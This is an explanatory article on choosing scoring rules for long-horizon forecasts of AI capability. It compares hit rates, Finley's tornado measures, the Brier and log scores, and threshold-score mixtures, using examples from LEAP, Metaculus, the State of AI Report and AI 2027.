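# Choosing scoring rules for long-horizon forecasts of AI capability

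## What it takes to score a forecast about AI progress

A forecast of AI progress is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do, when, or how well. Researchers collect such forecasts in surveys and tournaments, partly to give policymakers a firmer basis for decisions than the most vocal opinions. Checking a forecast against events requires a scoring rule, a formula that turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. Scoring rules date to 1950, when Glenn Brier proposed one for weather forecasts. The Brier score is still one of the most widely used.

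Most of the difficulty in scoring long-horizon forecasts of AI capability comes from the wait for an outcome. A weather forecaster knows by the next day whether it rained, but someone who forecasts AI capability for 2030 or 2040 waits years. By then the test used to measure capability may have changed, the forecaster may have changed their mind several times, and people may disagree about what happened.

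Every score from here on is a penalty, so lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that the literature also uses the opposite convention, and the two are easy to confuse. In the *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, higher is better, and a perfect log score is 0 while all others are negative. The review *Forecasting* (2020) gives better forecasters higher Brier scores, though most people who use that score would expect lower ones.

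### Whether, when and how far

Many of the best-documented examples come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy who answer five or six questions a month. The panel also includes 60 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier geopolitical tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

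Some of the panel's questions are about whether something will happen by a date, such as whether AI will solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040. (These are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.) Experts gave a probability for each date. For 2040, the median was 60%, with a quarter of the experts giving 81% or more and another quarter 30% or less.

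Other questions are about when something will happen. In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast the year in which most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly a system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost of human labor. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's answer in two parts: an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Together these form a probability distribution over dates, with the remaining 20% assigned to it not happening before 2100.

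The two parts are easy to misread. A forecaster who held exactly those numbers would put the chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 (80% of 50%) and 60% by 2065. For this forecaster, AGI becomes more likely than not sometime between 2050 and 2065, not by 2050. A distribution over dates gives the probability of AGI by any year, but only after this multiplication.

The ends of such a distribution can also be vague. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also covers the Millennium problems, but asks for a date. Its 17 forecasters had a combined median of December 2035, with 26.5% of their probability before 2030 and 7.3% after January 2070. The forecast didn't show how the probability was spread within either range.

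The remaining type of question is about how far some measure will have moved by a fixed date. For example, LEAP's panelists forecast the best score any AI model would have at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. They gave their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which are the values they thought the outcome had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. For the end of 2025, the experts' median answers were 23.3%, 31% and 41.3%.

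### One forecast from wording to score

The FrontierMath forecast is worth following from start to finish because part of it has already reached its resolution date and the rest has had problems.

Murphy and colleagues wrote a question that gave panelists a baseline (19%, by OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025), covered only the benchmark's three easier tiers, and named Epoch AI as the source of the result. They also specified that if Epoch AI changed the problems, the institute would commission a test on the April 2025 version. If nobody reported scores in the final year, perhaps because models had passed 90% and people had lost interest, at least three outside experts would help decide the outcome. If the problems had been in a model's training data, the institute might adjust or throw out the result.

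In June 2026, a major update to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the tiers that LEAP uses and removed five more. The LEAP panel's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 therefore concern the old version. To score them, someone will have to run the models of those years on the old problems, where a correct solution can be marked wrong if the answer key was wrong, or a few experts will have to estimate the results.

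Careful forecasters put a lot of effort into working out what a question means. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland forecasts the share of US ride-hailing trips in cars that meet Level 4, a grade on the standard scale of driving automation. Before looking at any trend, he considers whether the standards body might have redefined Level 4 by the time the question resolves. Over a long horizon, he has to forecast the definition as well as the technology. He also warns that a loosely worded question can leave 100 people forecasting 100 different questions.

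The next step is eliciting the forecasts. LEAP's panelists saw background material and either dragged points on a chart or typed in their percentiles, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on a whole survey. The organizers raised any FrontierMath forecast below 19% to 19%, since a best-ever score cannot fall, and dropped answers whose percentiles were out of order. These corrections affected fewer than 1% of forecasts across the surveys. A more serious limit is that three percentiles give no detail about half of each person's probability, the part below the lowest percentile or above the highest. This may not matter much for forecasts a few months out, but for 2030, surprises in either direction are much of what people want to know about.

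Forecasts also become outdated. By August 2025, before LEAP had published anything, Google's Gemini 2.5 had reached 29% on FrontierMath. Scores on a coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), rose even faster. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the panel's median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, so the 2030 answer will be at least that high. Forecasters would want to revise after such a result, so whoever scores them has to decide which version counts. LEAP takes the last answer given in a short window after each survey opens, and plans to repeat recurring questions every year. Metaculus keeps each prediction standing until the forecaster changes it, and averages the score over the question's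 whole scheduled life, which is 45 years for the Millennium question above. If the event happened, someone who said 10% for most of those years and 90% in the last month would score well on their final answer but poorly on the average.

Someone must then settle the question. This was easy for the first FrontierMath date, because Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 40.7%. The Millennium question is much harder to settle. Mayland read the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules and found that it recognizes a solution only after two years have passed since publication, so he put just 2% on the end of 2027, against 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. If AI helped to solve one of the open problems on the list in late 2026, the 2027 question would still resolve "no" on Mayland's reading, because the two years would not be up. A panelist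 who foresaw the solution and gave 2027 a high probability would then score worse than one who gave it a low probability because they thought AI was hopeless at mathematics.

Sometimes there is no outcome to score. LEAP dropped a question on AI in school classrooms because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. Metaculus annulled the part of *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* on FrontierMath's hardest tier, meaning that it closed that question without scoring anyone, though the three other benchmarks in the group have results. Many other questions take years to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks back at a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, in which only 38 of 172 questions had known outcomes about three years later. The next batch is due to resolve in 2030.

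Even with the outcome known to be 40.7%, one grader could mark the forecast wrong and another could mark it right without either making a mistake. The experts' median of 31% was 9.7 points too low, but the outcome fell inside their middle range, 0.6 points below its upper end.

### Proper, calibrated, discriminating

A good way to choose between graders is to compare the forecasts their scoring rules encourage. A scoring rule is proper if reporting your true belief gives you the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

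A scoring rule that looks obvious can reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Metaculus uses the example of a fair die and the question "will it land on 6?" Suppose the penalty is one minus the probability you gave to what happened. If you report your true belief of 1 in 6, or about 17%, your expected penalty is about 0.28. If you say 5% instead, it falls to 0.20, and if you say 0%, it falls to 0.17. The best strategy under this rule is to round every belief to 0% or 100%. The Brier score and the log score do not have this flaw.

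Propriety is a property of the scoring rule, while calibration and discrimination describe the forecaster. A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen. Discrimination is how well their forecasts separate the cases that happen from those that don't.

Suppose three people forecast ten milestones, five of which happen. Ana gives every milestone 50%, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish the milestones that happen from those that don't. Ben gives 80% to five milestones, four of which happen, and 20% to the other five, one of which happens. He is also calibrated, and he discriminates well. Carla gives 30% to each milestone that happens and 10% to each that doesn't. She discriminates perfectly, but her probabilities are much too low overall. The Brier score combines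 calibration and discrimination in one number, so Ana and Carla both score 0.25 despite their different faults, while Ben gets a better score of 0.16.

Meteorologists call discrimination "resolution". On forecasting platforms, and everywhere below, resolution means settling what the outcome of a question was.

### What the score is for

People score forecasts to rank forecasters, motivate them, help them learn, and tell decision-makers whom to trust. There may be no single scoring rule that serves all four purposes.

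For ranking, only differences between forecasters matter. Metaculus's Peer score compares each forecaster's log score with everyone else's on the same question, so the Peer scores on a question add up to zero. This is fair to people who picked hard questions, but it doesn't measure whether the group as a whole forecast well. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3% chance, and domain experts had given it 8.6%. The experts score clearly better, but a government that had planned around either number would have been unprepared.

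When a scoring rule is meant to motivate forecasters, propriety matters most, because the incentive acts before the outcome is known. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) proposes a single rule that both rewards contributions and encourages honest reports. These aims can conflict, though. Murphy and colleagues, who base their accuracy prizes on proper rules, concede that large prizes for the top few can still push people to report more extreme forecasts than they believe.

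Forecasters who want to learn from their errors need to know what they got wrong and in which direction, which a single penalty doesn't show. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, used no scoring rule in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Instead, they measured how fast the world was moving relative to the scenario and estimated about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. Scores on a leading coding benchmark were well below the prediction (74.5% by mid-2025 against 85%), while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead. This approach is useful for revising a model of AI progress, but it is a poor way to compare the two forecasters with anyone else. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Their first estimate was 58–66% by category of prediction, but individual predictions had a mean of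 75% and a median of 84%.

Trust is the hardest of the four because the outcomes decision-makers care about are usually still decades away. The natural plan is to find out who was accurate on short-run questions and then see what those people think about the long run, as LEAP's designers hope to do. In the 2022 tournament, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks. That result comes from 38 questions, few of them about AI, so it is too early to give up on the plan.

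Propriety doesn't settle the choice of rule either, since many rules are proper. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) calls the literature on choosing among them very sparse, and cites one approach that builds the rule from the decision-maker's own gains and losses. *Forecasting* also recommends fitting the rule to the decision. For example, a forecaster who gave 30% to a capability that arrived and one who gave 70% to a capability that didn't both get a Brier score of 0.49. A regulator who needs safeguards in place before a dangerous capability arrives would much rather have listened to the second forecaster.

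## Counting hits and misses

Many well-known predictions about AI came without a probability, so nobody can compute a Brier score or a log score for them. Graders usually mark them right or wrong instead. They turn each prediction into a claim with a threshold and a date, wait, and then grade it. The share of correct predictions is the hit rate, which goes up as forecasts get better. The share of misses is the matching penalty.

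Much of the judgment goes into choosing the threshold. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss because the number of US radiologists kept growing, by 17.3% from 2014 to 2023. That growth is a fair test of the advice about training, but a grader who chose the threshold of software reading scans better than radiologists by 2021 would need different evidence.

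### What to do with a partial hit

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has ended each edition since 2018 with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months. Each prediction specifies an event, a threshold and a deadline. A year later, the report's team grades them as hits, partials or misses and publishes a short reason for each grade. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the team counted 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses.

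A partial is a prediction that got the direction right but failed a specific condition. The event may have been smaller than predicted, a different company may have done it, or the measure may have just missed the threshold. The team reports a hit rate of 48% if only full hits count, and 57% if each partial earns half a point. Leaving partials out of the calculation or counting them as full hits would be equally defensible.

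| How partials count | 2018–2024 (59 predictions) | 2025 (10 predictions) | All 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As misses | 53% | 20% | 48% |
| As half a hit | 59% | 45% | 57% |
| Left out | 61% | 40% | 59% |
| As hits | 66% | 70% | 67% |

Counting partials as hits changes the overall rate by 19 points, and it changes the 2025 rate even more. The 2025 predictions included two hits, five partials and three misses. That makes 2025 by far the team's worst year if only full hits count, but it ties with 2023 and 2024 at 70% if partials count too.

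The team grades its own predictions, and it advises readers to treat the partials "with appropriate suspicion". Publishing every justification helps, since readers can change the marks they disagree with. Fixing the margin for a partial in advance, for example "within 10% of the threshold", would be stricter, because nobody would have to decide how close is close enough after seeing the result.

Timing causes many of the misses. In 2018 the team predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of US export controls. A 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model also missed its deadline but later came true. The team defends these marks by arguing that a forecast must be able to be wrong about timing.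 That seems right for a one-year forecast. For a 2040 milestone, though, a pass/fail mark gives the same score to a forecast that was a year early and a forecast of an event that never happens.

### What a hit rate rewards

To apply a hit rate to stated probabilities, a grader needs a cutoff. The natural one is 50%, with anything above it counted as "yes" and anything below it as "no". Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone is 70% likely. They have a 70% chance of a hit whether they report 51%, 70% or 99%, and a 30% chance if they report anything below 50%.

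On a fixed question, the rule is proper because no report beats the honest one, but it isn't strictly proper because every other report on the same side of 50% does equally well. A forecaster therefore has no reason to work out whether their belief is 60% or 95%, and a reader can't tell from the score who did. The cutoff also hides discrimination. Carla's forecasts separated the milestones perfectly but never went above 30%, so she gets only five out of ten right, while Ben gets eight with forecasts that separated them less cleanly.

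The incentives get worse when forecasters choose their own claims, as pundits and annual reports do. A claim's expected score is its probability of coming true, so forecasters can expect to score higher with a claim they think is 95% likely than with one they think is 60% likely. For example, someone who shared the median expert's beliefs about the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 could have claimed "above 23.3%", with a 75% chance of a hit, or "above 41.3%", with a 25% chance. The outcome was 40.7%, so the first claim would have been a hit and the second a miss, even though both express the same beliefs.

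The second claim missed by 0.6 points, but it would have received the same mark as a claim of "above 90%", which would have missed by almost 50.

The safest way to score well on rare events is to predict that nothing unusual will happen, but that tells readers nothing. The State of AI Report makes this point about its own predictions, most of which are for unlikely events. Suppose someone sees a 30% chance of a breakthrough that everyone else puts at 2%. Their estimate is valuable if they are right, but they should expect publishing "this will happen" to lower their hit rate.

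### Finley's tornadoes

Meteorologists ran into this problem in 1884. That spring, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day, on whether conditions favored tornadoes. The meteorologist Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, who is not the Murphy behind LEAP, pooled the results:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
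|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported that over 95% of his forecasts were correct. For the whole table, the figure is (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

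Finley's table also shows that "hit rate" is ambiguous. He was right in 96.6% of all his forecasts, but only 28% of his tornado warnings were followed by a tornado, and he had warned of 55% of the tornadoes that occurred. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching example from an Australian weather research center, uses "hit rate" for the 55%. The State of AI Report's rate is closest to the 28%, since it mostly covers claims that something will happen. Nobody lists the AI developments that the report's team failed to predict, so the bottom row of the table is missing and the team can't be compared with someone who always says "no".

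Within a few years, Finley's critics had proposed several replacement scores. In the formulas below, a is the number of hits (28), b false alarms (72), c misses (23), d correct "no" forecasts (2,680) and n the total. The number of hits expected by chance is r = (a + b)(a + c) / n, which is 1.8 here. A higher value is better for every score.

| Measure | Formula | Finley | Always "no" | Saying "yes" pays above |
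|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | (a + d) / n | 0.966 | 0.982 | 50% |
| Gilbert's ratio of verification, 1884 | a / (a + b + c) | 0.228 | 0 | 19% |
| Gilbert's ratio of success, 1884 | (a − r) / (a + b + c − r) | 0.216 | 0 | 19% |
| Peirce, 1884 | a / (a + c) − b / (b + d) | 0.523 | 0 | 2% |
| Doolittle, 1885 | (ad − bc)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] | 0.142 | undefined | 14% |
| Doolittle, 1888 | 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)] | 0.355 | 0 | 19% |

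Gilbert's first measure leaves out the easy "no" forecasts, and his second also subtracts the hits that a random guesser would get. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught and subtracted the share of quiet periods in which he raised a false alarm. M. H. Doolittle's 1888 formula gives the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement. According to Murphy, Doolittle derived it to show what Gilbert's correction would do to Finley's percentage and did not claim it had scientific value.

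All of these take away the reward for always saying "no", but forecasters can still game them. Gilbert saw that his ratio of verification depends on how common the event is. It gives 0.228 for Finley's tornado forecasts and 0.966 for his "no tornado" forecasts. When an event happens 80% of the time, always saying "yes" scores 0.8. Doolittle's 1885 formula squares the numerator, so someone whose every forecast is wrong gets a perfect score of 1.

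Peirce's measure rewards too many warnings. Each extra warning raises the score by 1/51 if a tornado comes and lowers it by only 1/2,752 if none does, so forecasters raise their expected score by warning whenever the chance of a tornado is above 51/2,803, or 1.8%. Suppose Finley had issued 400 warnings instead of 100 and caught 48 of the 51 tornadoes. Only 12% of his warnings would have been right, but Peirce's score would have risen from 0.52 to 0.81. Gilbert's ratio of success would have fallen from 0.22 to 0.10.

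The last column of the table applies the same reasoning to each measure, for a forecaster with Finley's record. Someone who sees a 10% chance of a tornado should say "yes" under Peirce's measure and "no" under all the others. The cutoff also shifts with the forecaster's own results so far, except under the share correct and Peirce's measure. This may be acceptable for a warning service that wants a particular balance between misses and false alarms. For AI milestones, though, a "yes" would partly reflect the forecaster's guess about how the grader will count.

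H. H. Clayton, who joined the debate in 1889, raised two objections that also apply to AI forecasts. He wanted graders to state how much latitude they allowed, so that personal judgment stayed out of the marks. He also noticed that percentages rise when the weather is settled. Similarly, a forecaster who always expects the status quo will score higher in a slow year for AI than in a fast one, so hit rates from different years aren't directly comparable.

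### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

Another way to grade a prediction is to measure how far off it was. Lifland and Kokotajlo did this for the scenario *AI 2027* with a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means events are on the scenario's schedule, 2 means they are moving twice as fast, and 0.5 means half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation is a rough example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, leading companies reached $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached it in October. Dividing the scenario's two or three months by the six or seven OpenAI took gives a multiplier between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the exact dates. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland gave the figure from the February 2026 grading as 44%.

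The scenario places the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. At an overall pace of about 65% of the scenario's, the jump would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

The averaging method alone can produce a gap as large as the one between that 65% and the roughly 75% of the July 2026 update. The February figures were lower when the two graders averaged within categories first than when they averaged the individual predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which the graders considered less informative than measures of what AI can do. Suppose those seven were exactly on pace and the other eight, split equally among four categories, progressed at half the predicted pace. The average over predictions would be 73% and the average over categories 60%. Averaging by category seems better here, since seven predictions about computing power aren't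 seven separate tests, but this is a judgment about what matters, and others could reasonably choose differently.

The multiplier also depends on the baseline. For the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, as measured by the evaluation group METR, Lifland and Kokotajlo found a multiplier of 1.04 against a central run of their April 2025 model, but 0.66 against the curve they had published, which contained an error. For the speed-up that AI gives to software research, the multiplier was only 0.17, mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. Kokotajlo explained on Second Thoughts that the slope was about what they had expected, but the whole line was lower.

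*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) puts the pace at 70–90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging method. It also drops the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions, and grades AI's speed-up of research separately for public and internal models. Removing old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it makes the update less useful as a record of accuracy, because one of the scenario's clearest shortfalls, on a coding benchmark in mid-2025, no longer counts.

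Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even their most aggressive model forecast had given this a less than 4% chance of happening by November. The speed-up from AI had been among the scenario's slowest items in February, and most of the scenario's later events depend on it.

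A scoring rule can be applied to that 4%, which is a probability, but not to the scenario itself. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) present the scenario in *AI 2027* as one of many possible futures. They later added a note explaining that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI, while their medians were somewhat later. If someone gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in 2027 and a smaller chance of arriving in each other year, 2027 is their most likely year, but they also think there is a 75% chance that AGI won't arrive then. A pass/fail grade in 2028 would probably be a miss even if their probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

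Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time. Even if every step is the most likely next one, the whole chain may be improbable. For example, ten independent steps that are each 80% likely have an 11% chance of all happening. Reality will almost certainly depart from the details of such a scenario somewhere, and the multiplier doesn't measure whether it departed by more than the writers expected.

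### When a hit rate is good enough

Hit rates are popular because anyone can understand "33 out of 69" and check it by going through the list of forecasts. Interpreting an average Brier score of 0.18 takes some training.

Hit rates also work for people who never state a probability, which includes most public commentators. Hinton called his prediction about radiologists "completely obvious". That could mean 90% or 99.9%, and a grader who picked one would be scoring their own guess about what Hinton meant. For claims like this, marking the prediction a hit or a miss under a published rule is probably the best anyone can do.

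Some of the weaknesses are easy to reduce. If everyone answers the same list of questions, nobody can raise their score by choosing easy ones. Reporting each forecaster's score alongside the score for always answering "no" guards against Finley's mistake. Publishing the counts of hits, partials and misses lets readers apply their own convention.

Pundits don't all answer the same questions, so whoever compiles their record chooses which predictions to include. As of September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its 11 predictions and marked one as a hit. The misses include predictions that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that it would write 90% of code. The site sets out to collect the loudest predictions, so its 20% hit rate is weak evidence of how well people forecast AI in general. Counting only the dramatic events that did happen would create the opposite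 bias, favoring whoever always predicts drama, which meteorologists call the forecaster's dilemma.

The site's one hit is the prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It credits this to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer who had bet on it against the researcher Paul Christiano. But people often bet on things they think are unlikely, if the odds are good enough. The prediction counts fully toward Yudkowsky's hit rate whether he thought the chance was 20% or 90%.

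## The Brier score and the log score for yes-or-no milestones

Once a forecaster states a probability, a grader no longer needs a cutoff. Suppose someone reports a probability p that a milestone will happen by a deadline. The two most common penalties are:

| | If the milestone happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (1 − p)² | p² |
| Log score | −ln p | −ln(1 − p) |

The Brier score and the log score are both 0 for a forecast that was certain and right. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69 whether or not the milestone is reached.

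Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop weather forecasters from "playing the system" by studying how they were graded instead of studying the weather. His formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives scores twice those of the version used here. In one example with ten forecasts, it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19 (0.095 on the scale from 0 to 1), while forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42 (0.21). *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the log score back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

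### Why honesty gives the lowest expected penalty

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p. With probability q the milestone happens and the Brier penalty is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it doesn't, and the penalty is p². The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term reflects how uncertain the event is and does not depend on the forecaster's report. The other term, the squared difference between the report and the belief, is the expected penalty for misreporting. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so only an honest report minimizes the expected score, which makes the Brier score strictly proper.

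For the log score, the expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope as p changes is

(p − q) / [p(1 − p)]

The derivative of the expected log penalty with respect to the report p is negative when p is below the true belief q and positive when p is above it. The expected penalty is therefore lowest only when p equals q, so the log score is strictly proper too.

Under the naive rule, a forecaster predicting the roll of a fair die did best by saying that a 6 had no chance. Under the Brier and log scores, the honest forecast of 1 in 6 does best. The expected Brier penalty is 0.139 for 1 in 6, 0.153 for 5% and 0.167 for 0%. The expected log penalties for the same forecasts are 0.45, 0.54 and infinity.

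One graph covers both proofs. It plots an honest forecaster's expected penalty against their belief q. For the Brier score this is the curve q(1 − q), a dome that peaks at 0.25 when q is 50%. For the log score it is a dome that peaks at 0.69. If a forecaster reports the same p whatever they believe, their expected penalty is a straight line in q that touches the dome at q = p and lies above it everywhere else. In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage used this relationship in reverse, to define a proper scoring rule from the tangent lines of any such dome. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with a general result for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and Gneiting and Raftery with the complete version, published in a journal in 2007.

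There are infinitely many domes, so there are infinitely many proper rules.

### The Olympiad forecasts under both rules

The table applies both rules to the two forecasts of Olympiad gold from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, with some other forecasts for comparison. AI systems reached that level, so the "if it happens" columns give the actual penalties.

| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if not | Log, if it happens | Log, if not |
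|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.693 |
| 8.6% (experts) | 0.835 | 0.0074 | 2.45 | 0.090 |
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.955 | 0.0005 | 3.77 | 0.023 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

The experts do better under both rules. But under the Brier score, both groups are close to the worst possible penalty of 1, and a forecast of 0.1% would have scored only slightly worse than the superforecasters' 2.3%. Under the log score, it would have scored much worse, because each tenfold cut in the probability adds 2.3 to the penalty if the milestone happens.

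A forecast should also get credit when nothing happens. On each similar question that resolves "no", the superforecasters' lower number scores better by 0.0069 under the Brier score and 0.067 under the log score. They would need about 17 such questions to make up for their worse score on the Olympiad question under the Brier score, and about 20 under the log score. The two rules also nearly agree on how often milestones like this must happen for the experts' 8.6% to be the better forecast. The threshold is 5.45% under the Brier score, which is the midpoint between the two forecasts, and 4.8% under the log score.

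The two scores differ much more when forecasters within a group disagree. If half of the superforecasters had said 0.1% and the other half 4.5%, the group's average would still be 2.3%. The average of their individual Brier scores would be 0.955, the same as the score of the average forecast to three decimal places. The average of their log scores would be 5.00, while the average forecast would score 3.77. Anyone comparing groups with the log score therefore needs to know whether the grader averaged the forecasts or the scores.

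### Zeros and caps

A forecaster who gives 0% to a milestone that is then reached gets an infinite log penalty, and no later success can bring their average back down. Adding a forecaster's log penalties across questions is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities they gave to what happened. This product is the probability they gave to the whole record, provided their forecasts on later questions took the earlier outcomes into account. A single zero makes the product zero, because the forecaster had ruled out the history that occurred.

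People sometimes say 0% when they mean "very unlikely", so platforms limit the resulting penalty. Metaculus, for instance, accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, which keeps the log penalty for a yes-or-no question below 7.

The log score remains proper when the grader limits how extreme a forecast can be. Suppose the grader treats every report below 0.1% as 0.1%. Someone who believes the chance is 1 in 100,000 gets the same score for reporting 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 or 0, so the grader can't distinguish between beliefs below 0.1%. Reporting the true belief is still a best choice but no longer the only one, which makes the rule proper but not strictly proper.

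Capping the log penalty does more harm than raising 0% forecasts to 1%. Suppose the grader caps the penalty at 4.6, which is what a 1% forecast receives if the milestone is reached. A superforecaster who believes the chance is 2.3% then has an expected penalty of 0.109 for reporting 2.3% and 0.106 for reporting 0%. Anyone whose belief is below about 2.7% minimizes their expected penalty by reporting 0%. The two rules have different effects because a forecast raised from 0% to 1% receives a penalty of 0.01 if the milestone isn't reached, while a 0% forecast under the capped penalty receives none.

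### Scoring rules as mixtures of decisions

Two proper rules can rank the same forecasters differently. To see why, suppose a ministry can prepare for a milestone. Preparation costs a fraction θ of the loss it would prevent, so preparing is worthwhile if the chance of the milestone is above θ. A ministry that relies on a forecast p therefore prepares only when p is above θ.

The ministry's penalty is its extra loss compared with someone who knew the outcome in advance. The penalty is θ if the ministry prepares and the milestone doesn't happen, 1 − θ if it doesn't prepare and the milestone happens, and zero otherwise. This scoring rule is the threshold score at θ.

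Schervish (1989), in *A general method for comparing probability assessors*, showed that, under mild technical conditions, every proper rule for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted mixture of threshold scores. The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight. The log score gives a threshold θ a weight of 1/[θ(1 − θ)], which is 4 at 50%, about 21 at 5% and about 101 at 1%. If the milestone happens, each threshold θ above the forecast p contributes 1 − θ. Integrating these contributions from p to 1 gives the Brier score, (1 − p)², with a constant weight of 2, and the log score, −ln p, with the log weights.

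The hit rate with a 50% cutoff fits the same scheme, with all the weight on a single threshold. It is proper but not strictly proper, because a strictly proper rule puts some weight on every interval of thresholds.

For the Olympiad, the two groups' scores differ only because of decision thresholds between 2.3% and 8.6%. The choice of forecast would not have affected someone who would act on a 1% chance or someone who needed 20%. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing how much each of these decisions matters.

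Proper rules can't rank two forecasters in opposite orders on a single yes-or-no question, because giving a higher probability to what happened never increases the penalty. They can over two or more questions. Suppose Dan gives 1% to each of 12 milestones, Eva gives 20% to each, and one happens. Dan has the better average Brier score (0.082 against 0.090), and Eva has the better average log score (0.339 against 0.393). At a threshold of 5%, Eva's forecasts would have led the ministry to prepare for all 12 milestones and waste 0.046 on average, while Dan's would have led it to prepare for none and lose 0.079. At 15%, the average loss is 0.138 with Eva's forecasts and 0.071 with Dan's. The losses are equal at 8.3%, or 1 in 12. The log score puts more weight than the Brier score on thresholds below that point, where Eva does better.

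Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, recommend plotting each forecaster's average threshold score against θ. They call this a Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy. If one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, that forecaster is better under every proper rule. If the curves cross, as Dan's and Eva's do, the diagram shows which forecaster each decision-maker should prefer.

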